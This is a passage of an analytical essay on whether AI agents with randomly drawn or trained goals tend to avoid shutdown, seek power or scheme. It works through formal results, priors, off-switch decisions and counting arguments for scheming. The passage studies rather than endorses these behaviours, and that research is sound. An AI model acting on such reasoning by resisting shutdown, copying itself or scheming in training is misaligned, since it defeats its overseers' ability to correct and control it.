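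Tarsney suggests that these results support the familiar claim about survival. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, the one that follows from doing nothing. If a surviving agent can get the same lottery by sitting still, survival includes everything that destruction offers. This is a reasonable idealisation for an accident that nobody else notices, but it is less convincing for an order to shut down, because people respond to disobedience. An agent that refuses the order and then sits still won't get the lottery it would have had by obeying. Tarsney also says that real options will rarely, if ever, stand in the relations of inclusion or interiority, since most choices close off something.

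### Options that symmetry cannot rank

Tarsney proves that there is no complete ranking of options by power in which a random agent tends to choose the higher-ranked of any two.

With three outcomes, his proof compares two machines. The removal machine lets the agent eliminate one outcome, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. The boosting machine lets the agent raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving the other two with 1/5 each. An agent with utilities of 0, 1 and 1 gets an expected utility of 1 from the removal machine, by eliminating the bad outcome, but only 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5 from the boosting machine. An agent with utilities of 1, 0 and 0 gets 3/5 from the boosting machine but only 1/2 from the removal machine.

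Symmetry doesn't exclude either kind of agent. Suppose we divide 99% of the probability equally among the three arrangements of 0, 1 and 1, and spread the remaining 1% evenly over all utility functions. This prior meets all three conditions, and a random agent drawn from it chooses the removal machine with a probability of at least 99%. If we use the arrangements of 1, 0 and 0 instead, the agent chooses the boosting machine with a probability of at least 99%. So for either machine, some prior that meets the conditions makes a random agent far more likely to choose it than the other.

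Less extreme priors disagree too. If the utilities from best to worst are *a*, *b* and *c*, the agent prefers the removal machine when

(a + b)/2 > (3a + b + c)/5, or equivalently 2(b − c) > a − b

This has probability 2/3 if the utilities are independent and uniform, and 1/2 if they are independent and exponential, rescaled to fit between 0 and 1. Both distributions have maximum entropy under some constraint, so choosing between them requires the same decision about constraints that changed the forecast at the junction.

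Tarsney attributes the disagreement to differences in how easy agents are to please. An agent that finds nearly every outcome excellent mostly wants protection from the few bad ones, while one that finds nearly every outcome worthless wants a better chance at the few good ones. These are different kinds of power, and we can't say which is greater until we know something about the process that produced the agent.

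### Near-absolute power

The ranking problem doesn't arise for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no agent can do better by its own standards. Tarsney adds that almost absolute power is almost as attractive, because expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries. He therefore expects convergence arguments to be more informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world of many competitors, where even the strongest can't hope for it and trying has serious drawbacks.

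Suppose that an agent is equally likely to get each of three outcomes if it does nothing. It can instead try to seize absolute power, which brings its best outcome if it succeeds and its worst if it fails. If the worst outcome is worth 0, the best 1 and the remaining one *m*, doing nothing is worth (1 + *m*)/3 and trying is worth *p*, the probability of success. Since *m* lies between 0 and 1, every agent tries if *p* is above 2/3 and none tries if *p* is below 1/3, whatever the prior over reward functions.

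When the probability of success *p* is between 1/3 and 2/3, whether an agent is likely to try depends on the prior. At *p* = 1/2, half of agents with independent uniform utilities try, compared with almost all hard-to-please agents and almost no easy-to-please ones. Making failure less painful lowers both thresholds, so an agent that expects mild consequences may try even when its chance of success is much lower.

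### Even odds between two acts

Gallow describes ignorance about an agent differently. He supposes that its desires give a number to each world, meaning each complete way that things might turn out, and calls them randomly sampled if our probabilities meet three conditions. (The formal version adds a smoothness requirement that prevents ties.)

1. The average value we expect the agent to place on a world, μ, is the same for every world.
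2. For any world, a value of at least μ + *x* is as likely as a value of at most μ − *x*.
3. Learning how much the agent values some worlds tells us nothing about how much it values others.

So in any one-off decision, the agent is as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse. Reflecting each value in any set of desires about μ turns a world worth 3 more than average into one worth 3 less. Conditions 2 and 3 make the reflected desires as probable as the originals, and the reflection reverses the sign of the difference in expected utility between the two acts. Every set of desires that favours A therefore has an equally probable counterpart that favours B.

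Reflecting values is a different symmetry from swapping them between outcomes. Suppose an agent can have room 3 for certain or let a coin decide between rooms 1 and 2. Under Gallow's conditions, it chooses the coin with probability 1/2. Now suppose one room, equally likely to be any of the three, is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. The agent chooses the coin if the good room is room 1 or 2, which has probability 2/3. If instead one room is worth 0 and the others are worth 1, it chooses the coin only if room 3 is the bad one, which has probability 1/3. Priors that meet Tarsney's conditions can come as close as we like to either case. The even odds therefore depend on the further assumption that the agent is as likely to be hard to please as easy to please.

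Even odds within each pair don't imply equal odds among three acts. In an example of Gallow's, the agent chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. The difference lies in how much each act leaves to chance. An act that leads to one world for certain could be wonderful or terrible from the agent's point of view. If it might lead to any of 100 worlds, the good and bad ones tend to cancel out and its expected utility is probably close to average. Acts that leave less to chance are therefore more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst. Gallow proves this for normally distributed desires, where our uncertainty about an act's expected utility is proportional to

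√( Σ P(W)² )

Here P(W) is the probability that the act leads to world *W*. The expression equals 1 for an act whose result is certain and 1/10 for an act that is equally likely to lead to any of 100 worlds.

He also proves that if each of *n* acts leads to its own separate worlds, the agent chooses any given act with a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1). An act is better than each of the other *n* − 1 acts half the time, and one that is better than some of the others is more likely to be better than the rest, because it is probably a good act. The probability that an act is best is also at most 1/2, because it can't be best more often than it is better than one particular alternative.

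At the junction, these limits put the probability of shutdown between 1/8 and 1/2 under every prior that meets Gallow's conditions. The earlier calculation that averaged shutdown's value over many later states gave 1/8, the lowest value in this range. So if we accept the conditions and the list of four acts, we can conclude that the agent is at least as likely to avoid shutdown as to accept it, but its probability of avoiding shutdown is at most 7/8, which is too low to call avoidance almost certain.

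### Whole plans and first steps

People expect agents to seek power mainly because power is useful later, which a one-off decision doesn't capture. Suppose an agent can see in advance ten prizes that will be offered one per day. Each day, it can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If the prizes' values are independent draws from one continuous distribution, then for any two complete plans, such as taking the first prize and taking the seventh, each is equally likely to be the better one. But nine of the ten plans begin with waiting, so the agent waits on the first day with probability 90%.

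Gallow concludes that random desires produce a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. This bias appears whether the agent is "resolute", and sticks to a plan it picked at the start, or "sophisticated", and chooses each step by predicting what it will want to do afterwards. The same reasoning gives a bias against the agent changing its own desires. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and later pick *a* or *b*, or change them in a way that will certainly make it pick *a*. It then compares the better of the two worlds it could reach by keeping its desires with the third world it would reach by changing them. If the values of the three worlds are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the agent keeps its desires with probability 2/3.

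But a preference for more choices can lead an agent to risk death. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time it survives, it gets the same choice again. Many plans begin with a round of roulette and only one begins with the safe option, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play.

These results fit those of Turner and colleagues better than the two papers' conclusions suggest. If the junction's three rooms lie behind one door, both approaches favour the door over shutdown when the rewards are independent and alike. The papers differ in emphasis largely because Turner and colleagues start from environments in which shutdown closes off options, while Gallow starts from Bostrom's list of instrumental values and asks whether random desires favour each item across decisions in general.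 Most items fail this test because in some decisions they don't bring more choices. Gallow says he knows of no natural way to spread probabilities over the decisions an agent might face. So we lack a measure over situations as well as one over goals, and we can't tell from either paper how often real decisions resemble Pac-Man rather than Russian roulette.

Gallow also sets a different standard from Turner and colleagues. An act passes his test for convergence if its probability is above 1/*n*, and he stresses that this probability can still be very low. For example, people asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but still very unlikely to say it. Turner and colleagues compare groups of options, so their majorities can be large even when each option in the group is improbable.

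The conclusions also depend on what the agent can care about. Gallow thinks that real decisions are "grand world" decisions, in which the agent may value how it got somewhere as well as where it ended up. Reaching room 1 through door A is then a different world from reaching it through door B, so there are five worlds instead of three rooms. With independent, identically distributed values, the best world lies behind door A with probability 3/5. The other two fifths of agents strictly prefer door B, which no agent could do when only the rooms mattered. Tarsney similarly concedes that no goal is absolutely convergent if agents can intrinsically dislike seeking power to an arbitrarily strong degree, though he expects the weaker results to survive if a liking for power is equally probable.

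### When similar worlds have similar values

In an online discussion of Gallow's early draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, a reader objected that the usual claim about power concerns an agent's first steps, so even odds between complete plans don't address it. The reader imagined a world described by 1,000 numbers and an agent that can edit them over a million steps. The agent can make small edits from the start, or first improve its technology and then make edits ten times as large. An agent may be equally likely to prefer either of any two particular plans, even though almost every agent's best plan begins with improving technology.

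The reader is right about the logic, as the ten prizes show. Gallow replied that two biases oppose each other in such a case. More plans may begin with seeking power, but those plans may also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which effect would be larger. The reader then proposed removing both effects by making the world predictable and keeping the number of available actions the same.

With those changes, the answer depends on Gallow's third condition. If the agent values every world independently, larger edits give it no advantage, because they lead to just as many worlds as small edits do. But other readers thought this condition implausible, since worlds that share features should have similar values. One suggested a Gaussian process, which can correlate the values of neighbouring worlds. Small edits then lead to worlds that the agent values almost equally, while large edits lead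 to worlds whose values vary more, and the best world is more likely to be among those.

A case with four worlds shows the size of the effect. A weak tool can lead to either of two worlds, and a powerful tool to either of two others. If the agent's values for the four worlds are independent draws from one distribution, each tool is equally likely to lead to the best world. If the weak tool's two worlds are so alike that the agent values them equally, they count as one, and the agent chooses the powerful tool with probability 2/3.

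The objection to independence can either strengthen or weaken the case for convergence. It weakens the case when the three rooms at the junction are nearly identical, because they then behave like the single merged room, which lowers the probability of avoiding shutdown towards 1/2. To tell which effect applies, we have to know which worlds the agent treats as similar.

The objection also affects Gallow's theorems unequally. Under a Gaussian process with a constant average, the odds between two acts are still even, because reflecting the values about that average gives equally probable desires. But the lower limit of 1/2^(n−1) no longer holds. Suppose an agent can set a thermostat to 18, 20 or 22 degrees, and its preferences vary so smoothly that 20 is almost always worth about the average of the other two. The middle setting will hardly ever be best, whereas under independence it would be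 best with a probability of at least 1/4.

Thorstad reads Gallow as showing that we can't predict problematic power-seeking without more substantive assumptions about agents. He wants those assumptions to cover how an agent learns and what environment it trains in. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who also discuss Gallow's results, say that the exact force of convergence arguments "remains under investigation". They point out that a state can seek power without destroying all its rivals, perhaps because it places modest value on the people living in them.

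### Keeping several priors

An observer who can't justify choosing one prior can keep a set of them, update each on the same evidence, and report the lowest and highest results. Philosophers call this approach imprecise probability. Tarsney's theorems already have this form, since they hold for every distribution in his class, but most sets of priors yield fewer shared conclusions.

At the junction, the probability of avoiding shutdown is 1/2, 3/4 or 12/13, depending on how finely the modeller divides the rooms. If the observer then learns something about the agent that is 20 times as likely for an agent that would accept shutdown as for one that would avoid it, Bayes' rule divides the odds of avoidance by 20, whichever prior the observer started from.

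| Prior probability of avoidance | Prior odds | Odds after the evidence | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 20 | 5% |
| 3/4 | 3 to 1 | 3 to 20 | 13% |
| 12/13 | 12 to 1 | 12 to 20 | 38% |

Under all three priors, avoidance was at least as likely as acceptance before the evidence and is less likely than acceptance after it. The observer can therefore conclude that the agent will probably accept shutdown, without deciding how many states a room contains. The highest odds of avoidance are still 12 times the lowest, and more evidence of this kind won't change that ratio, but enough of it makes the ratio unimportant. After another independent piece of equal strength, the probabilities of avoidance would be about 0.2%, 0.7% and 3%. Repeating the same test wouldn't have this effect, because the result wouldn't be independent.

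The figure of 20 is also a judgement. If the observer thinks the evidence is between 5 and 20 times as likely given acceptance, the range runs from 5% to 71%, and the observer can no longer say whether acceptance is more likely than not. Estimating this factor more precisely may be more useful for predicting a real system than arguing about how to count rooms.

The observer must also decide which priors belong in the set. A modeller who divides the rooms into 300 states starts with odds of 300 to 1 in favour of avoidance, and still gives it a probability of 94% after the evidence. An observer who excludes no priors can never learn, because however strong the evidence, some prior is extreme enough to give avoidance a probability of 99% afterwards, while another gives it 1%. The observer must therefore reject some priors in advance, which requires the same kind of reasons as choosing a single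 prior, though weaker ones will do.

Imprecise probability formalizes the position of the forum critic who would rather refuse a bet than name a number. Consider a ticket that pays $1 if the agent avoids shutdown. If the three priors give probabilities ranging from 5% to 38%, then under all of them an observer can expect to profit by buying the ticket below 5 cents or selling it above 38 cents. At 20 cents, whether to buy or sell depends on the prior, and the observer can reasonably decline to trade.

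### Decisions with unequal stakes

People who run an AI system sometimes have to make decisions that depend on how likely the agent is to avoid shutdown. For example, they may have to decide whether to install a separate off switch that works even if the agent resists. Suppose that the switch costs 1 unit and that, without it, an agent that avoids shutdown does *L* units of damage. Installing the switch is worthwhile if the probability that the agent avoids shutdown is above 1/*L*.

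- If *L* is 100, the threshold is 1%. All three updated priors are above it, so they all favour the switch.
- If *L* is 10, the threshold is 10%. The prior that now gives 5% opposes the switch, and the other two favour it.
- If *L* is 2, the threshold is 50%, and all three oppose the switch.

A range of probabilities is therefore enough for a decision whenever the threshold lies outside it. When one mistake is much worse than the other, the threshold is close to 0 or 1, and even a wide range may not include it. Tarsney makes this point when he says that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be "more than enough to worry about", and that the precise probabilities in a sense don't matter.

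When the threshold falls inside the range, the operators need another rule. A cautious rule compares the worst expected loss of each choice. With *L* at 10, going without the switch has an expected loss of up to 3.75 units, while installing it has a loss of 1, so under this rule they should install it. A permissive rule allows any choice that has the lowest expected loss under at least one prior in the set, so here it allows both. Caution seems appropriate when the damage is irreversible, but it makes the choice depend on the most pessimistic prior, and a critic can always ask why that prior is in the set. The cautious rule also gives less guidance when both choices are dangerous, for example if an attacker could use the off switch to disable a hospital's systems.

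The damage figure also depends on how likely an agent that avoids shutdown is to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that agents will pursue some power from the claim that they will pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently, and argues that the theorems support at most the weaker claim. Suppose *L* is the cost of such a catastrophe, and an agent that avoids shutdown has a 1% to 50% chance of causing one. The probability of catastrophe then ranges from about 0.05% to 19%. With *L* at 100, the 1% threshold now falls inside that range, so the priors no longer all lead to the same decision about the switch. If the catastrophe would cost 10,000 times as much as the switch, the threshold is 0.01%, and installing the switch is worthwhile under every prior in the set.

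## How does conditioning on training change the prior?

The obvious evidence about a trained agent is its training. If an agent in a video game has learned to run towards a coin, we can rule out every reward function under which it should have run the other way. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) asked whether the reward functions that remain still favour avoiding shutdown, in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They proved that most do, under a list of assumptions, but one step of the proof needs a further assumption. Once we add it, training has no effect on the answer.

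### The goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar divide the states of an environment into those the agent visited during training and those it didn't. A reward function belongs to the training-compatible goal set if, in every visited state, no action has a higher expected return under that function than the one the trained agent chooses.

The set usually contains many functions besides the training reward. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes functions that reward reaching the coin and functions that reward reaching the end. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training gives the agent one function from this set, each equally likely.

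A uniform draw requires a limit on rewards. The paper doesn't state one, so suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Drawing uniformly from the set is then the same as starting with a uniform prior over all reward functions and conditioning on the agent's training behaviour being optimal.

### The swap

After training, the agent is in a state it has never visited. One action is certain to lead to a shutdown state, also unvisited, where the agent receives one reward and then no more. The other actions lead to other states.

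Call a state revisitable if the agent has some policy that keeps bringing it back there with probability 1. For a revisitable state *x* that the agent can reach, let V be the expected number of visits under such a policy, with later visits discounted:

V = P(s₁ = x) + γP(s₂ = x) + γ²P(s₃ = x) + …

V grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so it exceeds 1 if γ is close enough to 1. For a room that the agent enters immediately and never leaves, V is 1/(1 − γ).

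Now take a reward function that makes shutdown strictly the best choice. Let *a* be its reward for shutdown and *b* its reward for a revisitable state with V above 1. Going to that state is worth at least V·*b*, because no reward along the way is negative. Shutdown is better, so

a > V·b ≥ b

Swap the two rewards. Shutdown is now worth *b*, and going to the other state is worth at least V·*a*. Since

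V·a > a > b

the agent now avoids shutdown. If there are *n* such states, there are *n* possible swaps. Each one moves the old shutdown reward, which was higher than the reward of any of those states, to a different state, so no two swaps can produce the same function. By the retargetability theorem, the functions that favour avoiding shutdown outnumber those that favour shutdown by at least *n* to 1. Swapping two rewards doesn't change the volume of a region, so the same ratio holds for a uniform draw, and the agent avoids shutdown with a probability of at least *n*/(*n* + 1). With three rooms, this is at least 3/4.

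The result depends on the following assumptions, most of which Krakovna and Kramar list themselves and invite others to relax:

- The agent learns a goal in training, and a reward function over states can describe it.
- The agent acts optimally for that goal, both on the training data and in the new situation.
- Training picks the goal uniformly from the training-compatible set.
- The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions.
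- No reward is negative.
- The agent collects the shutdown reward only once.
- The discount rate is high enough to make V greater than 1 for at least one revisitable state within reach.
- The new state and the shutdown state are both unvisited, and the agent can't get from the new state to any state it visited in training.

Because of the last assumption, the theorem doesn't cover an important case, where developers trained the agent to shut down on request and its goal treats every shutdown as the same state. Shutdown is then a state the agent visited in training, so swapping shutdown's reward with a room's could make the agent's training behaviour suboptimal.

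### How often shutdown pays

In the original junction example, the agent collected a reward at every step after shutting down, just as it would in a room. Krakovna and Kramar's agent collects it once, which makes a great difference. With a discount rate of 0.9, a room is worth ten times its reward. If shutdown's reward is *x*, shutdown is best only if all three rooms have rewards below *x*/10. For uniform rewards between 0 and 1, this has probability (*x*/10)³, and averaging over *x* gives

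1/1000 × 1/4 = 1/4000

Shutdown is best with probability 1/4 if it gives reward at every step. The guarantee that the agent avoids shutdown with probability at least 3/4 holds in both cases, but when shutdown gives reward only once, the actual probability is 99.975%. That probability also depends on the discount rate, which had no effect when every end state gave reward forever. The probability that shutdown is best is 1/32 at a discount rate of 0.5 and one in four million at 0.99.

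The assumption that no reward is negative is just as important. The table shows the probability that shutdown is best for three ranges of uniform rewards, with a discount rate of 0.9.

| Range of rewards | Shutdown pays once | Shutdown pays at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.025% | 25% |
| −1 to 1 | 13% | 25% |
| −1 to 0 | 86% | 25% |

Subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change an agent's optimal behavior if the rewards continue forever, but it can if shutdown ends them, because an agent that gets a negative reward in every state would rather get one than many. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) mentions an earlier model in which every reward is negative except for a zero at shutdown. An optimal agent in that model shuts down as soon as it can, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful.

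Which column applies depends on what the agent cares about. An agent that wants a high game score can't raise it after the game ends, but one that wants the world to be a certain way may value what happens after it shuts down, so the second column fits it better. We can't tell from the size of the goal set which kind of agent training produces.

### A door the agent never opened

The proof works only if the swapped function is still in the training-compatible set, since Turner and Tadepalli require permuted settings to be admissible. Krakovna and Kramar argue that the swapped function is always in the set, because the rewards of unvisited states don't affect the rewards the agent received in training. That premise is true, but whether a function belongs to the set also depends on the rewards the agent would have received if it had acted differently.

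Suppose an agent spent its whole training in a workshop, where it learned to stay put and collect a reward at each step. The workshop has a door to each of the three rooms, and the agent never opened any of them. After training, its developers place it at the junction, from which it can't get back to the workshop. This setup satisfies every assumption on the list.

One compatible reward function gives 0.5 to the workshop, 0.9 to shutdown and 0.05 to each room. With a discount rate of 0.9, shutdown is the better choice at the junction, since a room yields a total discounted reward of only 0.5. If we swap the rewards of shutdown and room 1, room 1 gets 0.9. An agent with this new reward function should have left the workshop for room 1 during training, so the new function isn't in the compatible set.

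This changes the odds at the junction. The effect is easiest to see when shutdown gives a reward at every step. Staying in the workshop was optimal only if its reward was higher than all three rooms' rewards, which has probability 1/4. For shutdown to be best at the junction as well, the workshop and shutdown must have the two highest rewards of the five, which has probability 1/10. Given the training behaviour, shutdown is therefore best with probability (1/10) ÷ (1/4), or 2/5, and the agent avoids it with probability 3/5.

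The published guarantee can also fail when shutdown gives a reward only once. With a discount rate of 0.1, V is 10/9 for each room, which is still above 1. The guarantee therefore implies that the agent avoids shutdown with probability at least 3/4, but the actual probability is about 66%. At a discount rate of 0.9, the probability is so far above 3/4 that it can fall somewhat without breaking the guarantee.

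We can repair the proof by also assuming that no action available in a training state, tried or untried, can start a path to any of the states whose rewards we swap. The swapped rewards then don't affect what was optimal in training. The assumption is plausible for a game with separate levels, but much less so for a system that can run commands on a computer, where in almost any situation some untried command leads somewhere new.

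Another repair is to change the definition to require only that the agent's behaviour be better than the alternatives it tried. This may describe training more accurately, because developers can't reward an action the agent never takes. But the set then includes goals the agent could have served better by opening a door, and it becomes harder to explain why the agent would act optimally at the junction when it didn't in the workshop.

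### Why training leaves the odds unchanged

Suppose we adopt the first repair. Let *v* be the rewards of the visited states, *u* the rewards of the unvisited states, and *T* the agent's behaviour in training. If the prior treats *v* and *u* as independent, and the probability of *T* depends only on *v*, Bayes' rule gives

p(u | T) = p(u) · [ ∫ p(T | v) p(v) dv ] / p(T) = p(u)

The integral equals p(*T*), so the two cancel. Whatever the agent did in training, our beliefs about the unvisited states stay as they were.

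At the junction, everything that affects the agent's choice is in *u*. The observer's probability of avoidance is the same after training as before, whether it started at 3/4 or 10%, and a million more episodes in the same states wouldn't change it.

A uniform draw from the training-compatible set is a special case. With the repair, the set combines every compatible list of visited rewards with every possible list of unvisited rewards, so the unvisited rewards remain uniform and independent. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is a good answer to the claim that fitting the training data must by itself remove the incentive to avoid shutdown. But the majority in the theorem comes from the uniform prior over unvisited states, and the proof does not independently justify that prior.

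In an online discussion of the paper, a critic gave a reason to doubt it, using the example of an agent, drawn as a mouse, that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse tended to head for both that corner and the cheese. Few functions in the training-compatible set would lead it to do either, because most of them assign arbitrary rewards to the new states. If the mouse could settle on any of 100 squares and their rewards were independent, it would have only a 1% chance of choosing the cheese.

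A co-author of the paper replied that the set can't predict behaviour in general but can still predict a tendency to seek power. This is possible because a forecast about a large group of options can be right even when forecasts about single options are poor. But both predictions rely on the same assumption about unvisited states, and the mouse's behaviour is evidence against that assumption.

### No free lunch

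Machine learning researchers encountered the same problem in the 1990s, when David Wolpert and others proved the no-free-lunch theorems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. After tasting six kinds, we have to guess whether each of the other two is tasty.

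There are four possibilities for the remaining two bowls. Any guessing rule gets both right under one possibility, one right under two, and neither right under the last. If all four are equally probable, every rule has an expected error of 1/2, so even if all six bowls so far were disgusting, we have no reason to expect the seventh to be.

Scientists often choose between learning methods by cross-validation, testing each method on data held back from its training and keeping the one that does best. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) shows that if all problems are equally probable, keeping the *worst* method works just as well on average, counting only errors on cases outside the training set.

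Wolpert uses the uniform distribution to show that a method's performance depends on how well it suits the problems it is applied to. He doesn't recommend the distribution itself. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give more weight to the criticism that a uniform distribution amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, which they trace to George Boole in 1854. That assumption is also why giving every sequence of honey badgers the same probability left the probability for the next badger at 50%.

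The unvisited states are like the untasted bowls, and the observer trying to predict the agent is like the learner. The no-free-lunch theorems don't justify treating the rewards of different states as independent, but they don't provide an alternative assumption either. Wolpert points out that showing the real distribution isn't uniform doesn't establish which method to use. Likewise, an observer who rejects independence still has to specify how the unvisited states resemble the visited ones.

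Sterkenburg and Grünwald's solution is to state the assumptions openly as a model and judge a method's performance relative to that model. For reward functions, a simple model is that different states share features.

### Rewards built from shared features

Suppose a state's reward is a weighted sum of its features:

R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s)

The two-goal agent from an earlier example gives weight *w* to progress and 1 − *w* to obedience. Suppose it receives an order to stop. Obeying leads to a state with 1 unit of obedience, and ignoring it leads to a state with *g* units of progress. The agent ignores the order if *gw* > 1 − *w*, that is, if *w* > 1/(1 + *g*).

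In a new situation, *g* is 4, so the agent disobeys if *w* is above 0.2. The agent has never visited either of the states it could reach there, but in training it obeyed similar orders when less progress was at stake. The table gives the probability that it disobeys in the new situation under two priors.

| Training behaviour | *w* uniform | *w*² uniform |
|---|---|---|
| None observed | 80% | 96% |
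| Obeyed when *g* was 1 | 60% | 84% |
| Obeyed when *g* was 3 | 20% | 36% |
| Obeyed when *g* was 4 | 0% | 0% |

For example, obeying when *g* was 3 shows that *w* is at most 0.25. Only values between 0.2 and 0.25 would now lead to disobedience, and they make up a fifth of the remaining probability if *w* is uniform. The two priors disagreed at the start, but training brings them together. If every state had a separate, independent reward, training would not have changed any of these figures.

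Conditioning on training may not change our beliefs about how much the agent values features that never varied in training. Suppose that ignoring the order would also let the agent copy itself to another computer, which was never possible before. We then need a third weight for the value of copying itself, and if that weight is independent of the other two, training leaves our beliefs about it unchanged.

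Training can also fail to separate two features that always occur together. Suppose the agent gives weight *a* to the coin and *b* to the end of the level. If the two are always in the same place in training, the agent's behaviour there depends only on *a* + *b*. In a new level where they are apart, the agent heads for the end if *b* is greater than *a*. If the prior is symmetric in *a* and *b*, the probability that *b* is greater is 1/2 before and after training.

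Thorstad argues that such failures become less likely as systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of environments. The feature model supports this to some extent, since varied training tends to separate features that would otherwise occur together. He also reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rejected a strategy of collecting keys and ignoring chests, and explained why it would be a mistake. This shows that GPT-4o could recognise the intended goal, but it is weaker evidence about what such a system would do over a long task, because answering a question about a strategy is a different behaviour from following one.

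Even when training affects beliefs about new states, it can make them less accurate. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent trained to shut itself down. Steps towards shutdown are useful for this goal, and the agent may come to value them for their own sake. Suppose shutdown gives a single reward of 1 and the discount rate is 0.9, so that standing beside the off switch has a value of 0.9. If the agent mistakes this value for a reward it collects at each step, waiting beside the switch forever has a value of 0.9/(1 − 0.9), or 9. The agent then stays on, because 9 is more than the 1 it would get for shutting down.

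### Replacing the other assumptions

The assumption that the agent can't reach any training state from the new state makes the new situation completely separate from training. Gunter and colleagues instead measure the distance between environments, using both their rewards and their transitions. Suppose that every policy within ε of the best possible value reaches shutdown in fewer than *N* steps on average. In a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best then takes fewer than *N* + 1 steps on average, unless it "plays dead" by going to a state that closely resembles shutdown but can be left. Adding such a state can produce an agent that never shuts down, however small the change is by their measure.

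This result is more reassuring than Krakovna and Kramar's, but it applies to a different case, where we know a reward function for which the agent is nearly optimal. An observer with a prior over reward functions doesn't know such a function. Gunter and colleagues also prove a result that doesn't need a reward function, for systems such as language models. It bounds how fast the probability of shutdown can fall as the system's inputs move away from those in testing.

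Developers can also change which situations affect training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares maximising expected reward across training environments with minimising the worst expected regret, where regret is how far the agent falls short of the best possible result. Suppose the coin and the end of the level are apart in one level in 1,000. An agent that ignores the coin loses only about 0.1% of its expected reward, so training that gets within 1% of the maximum could easily produce it. But its regret in that one level is maximal. The paper proves that agents can learn the wrong goal under approximate maximisation of expected reward but not under minimax regret. In its grid-world experiments, methods based on regret were more robust, though they didn't always find the minimax policy. These methods also can't help with situations absent from the training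 environments.

The uniform draw is perhaps the least realistic assumption, and Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, offer an alternative that they fitted to data. They trained agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in small mazes, in either one or two stages. They then placed each agent in new mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. In their model, an object's value is a weighted sum of its features, and training on an object moves the weights by the shortest route that brings its value up to a fixed target. If all features are equally easy to learn, the update is approximately

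new weights = old weights + [(target − old value) / (f · f)] · f

where *f* lists the object's features. Suppose that the target is 4 and the weights start at 0. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a weight of 2 each, so a red ring, which the agent has never seen, is already worth 2. If the agent then trains on a blue cross, which is also worth 2, the missing 2 units are divided between blue and cross. The weights are now 2 for red, 3 for cross and 1 for blue. The red cross is worth 5 and the blue cross only 4, so the agent prefers its old goal to its latest one.

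The full model allows some features to be easier to learn than others. In these agents, shape usually mattered more than colour. If shape is twice as salient as colour, training on a red cross makes a blue cross worth 3.2 and a red ring 0.8, a fourfold difference because salience enters the calculation twice. The model used one set of 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents, and a version fitted only to agents trained in one stage predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages.

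In geometric terms, Brown and Young replace a random draw from the compatible goals with the compatible goal nearest to where the agent started. This rule makes definite predictions about unvisited states, and their experiments support those predictions. But the experiments tested only one kind of network on one kind of task, choosing between coloured shapes, so we can't use the fitted saliences to infer how an agent would value shutdown.

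Real agents also don't behave optimally in training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that many current models probably don't learn some forms of cheating that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them during training. The agent's actual goal may then lie outside the training-compatible set. The essay instead treats a motivation's probability as depending on how strongly training favours the behaviour it produces and on an implicit prior that covers everything else, such as what the model learned from human text. It compares this to Bayesian updating.

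Anthropic, a language-model developer, describes a related idea called the persona selection model, in which a language model simulates a character whose traits largely determine how the assistant behaves. A prior over characters is very different from a prior with independent rewards, because seeing that a character is honest in familiar situations should raise our confidence that it will be honest in unfamiliar ones.

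The independence result has a counterpart in the behavioural selection model. An agent might seek reward for its own sake, seek it to gain power later, or follow habits that happen to earn it. If all three motivations produce the same behaviour in training, that behaviour is equally probable under each, so the odds between them remain the same as in the implicit prior. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, stresses that these motivations can still lead to very different behaviour after deployment. It also says that the original model leaves out the effects of an AI's own reflection and deliberation, which might be the main influence on its motivations. If so, even a correct distribution over goals at the end of training could be out of date by the time the agent faces a shutdown decision.

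## Do counts of possible goals predict what gradient descent finds?

Many goals can fit the same training data, and the training method determines which of them a network learns. Nearly all current systems are trained with gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters (the numbers that set its behaviour) in many small steps, each meant to reduce its error or raise its reward on a batch of examples. Some people expect gradient descent to produce whatever kind of goal is most numerous. The best-known argument of this form is about scheming, which means performing well in training in order to gain power later.

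### Carlsmith's strict and hazy arguments

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, imagines developers who reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode of training. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well: the coins, something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer can want almost anything, such as paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, as long as doing well in training is a good way to get power later. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers among the models that score well, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

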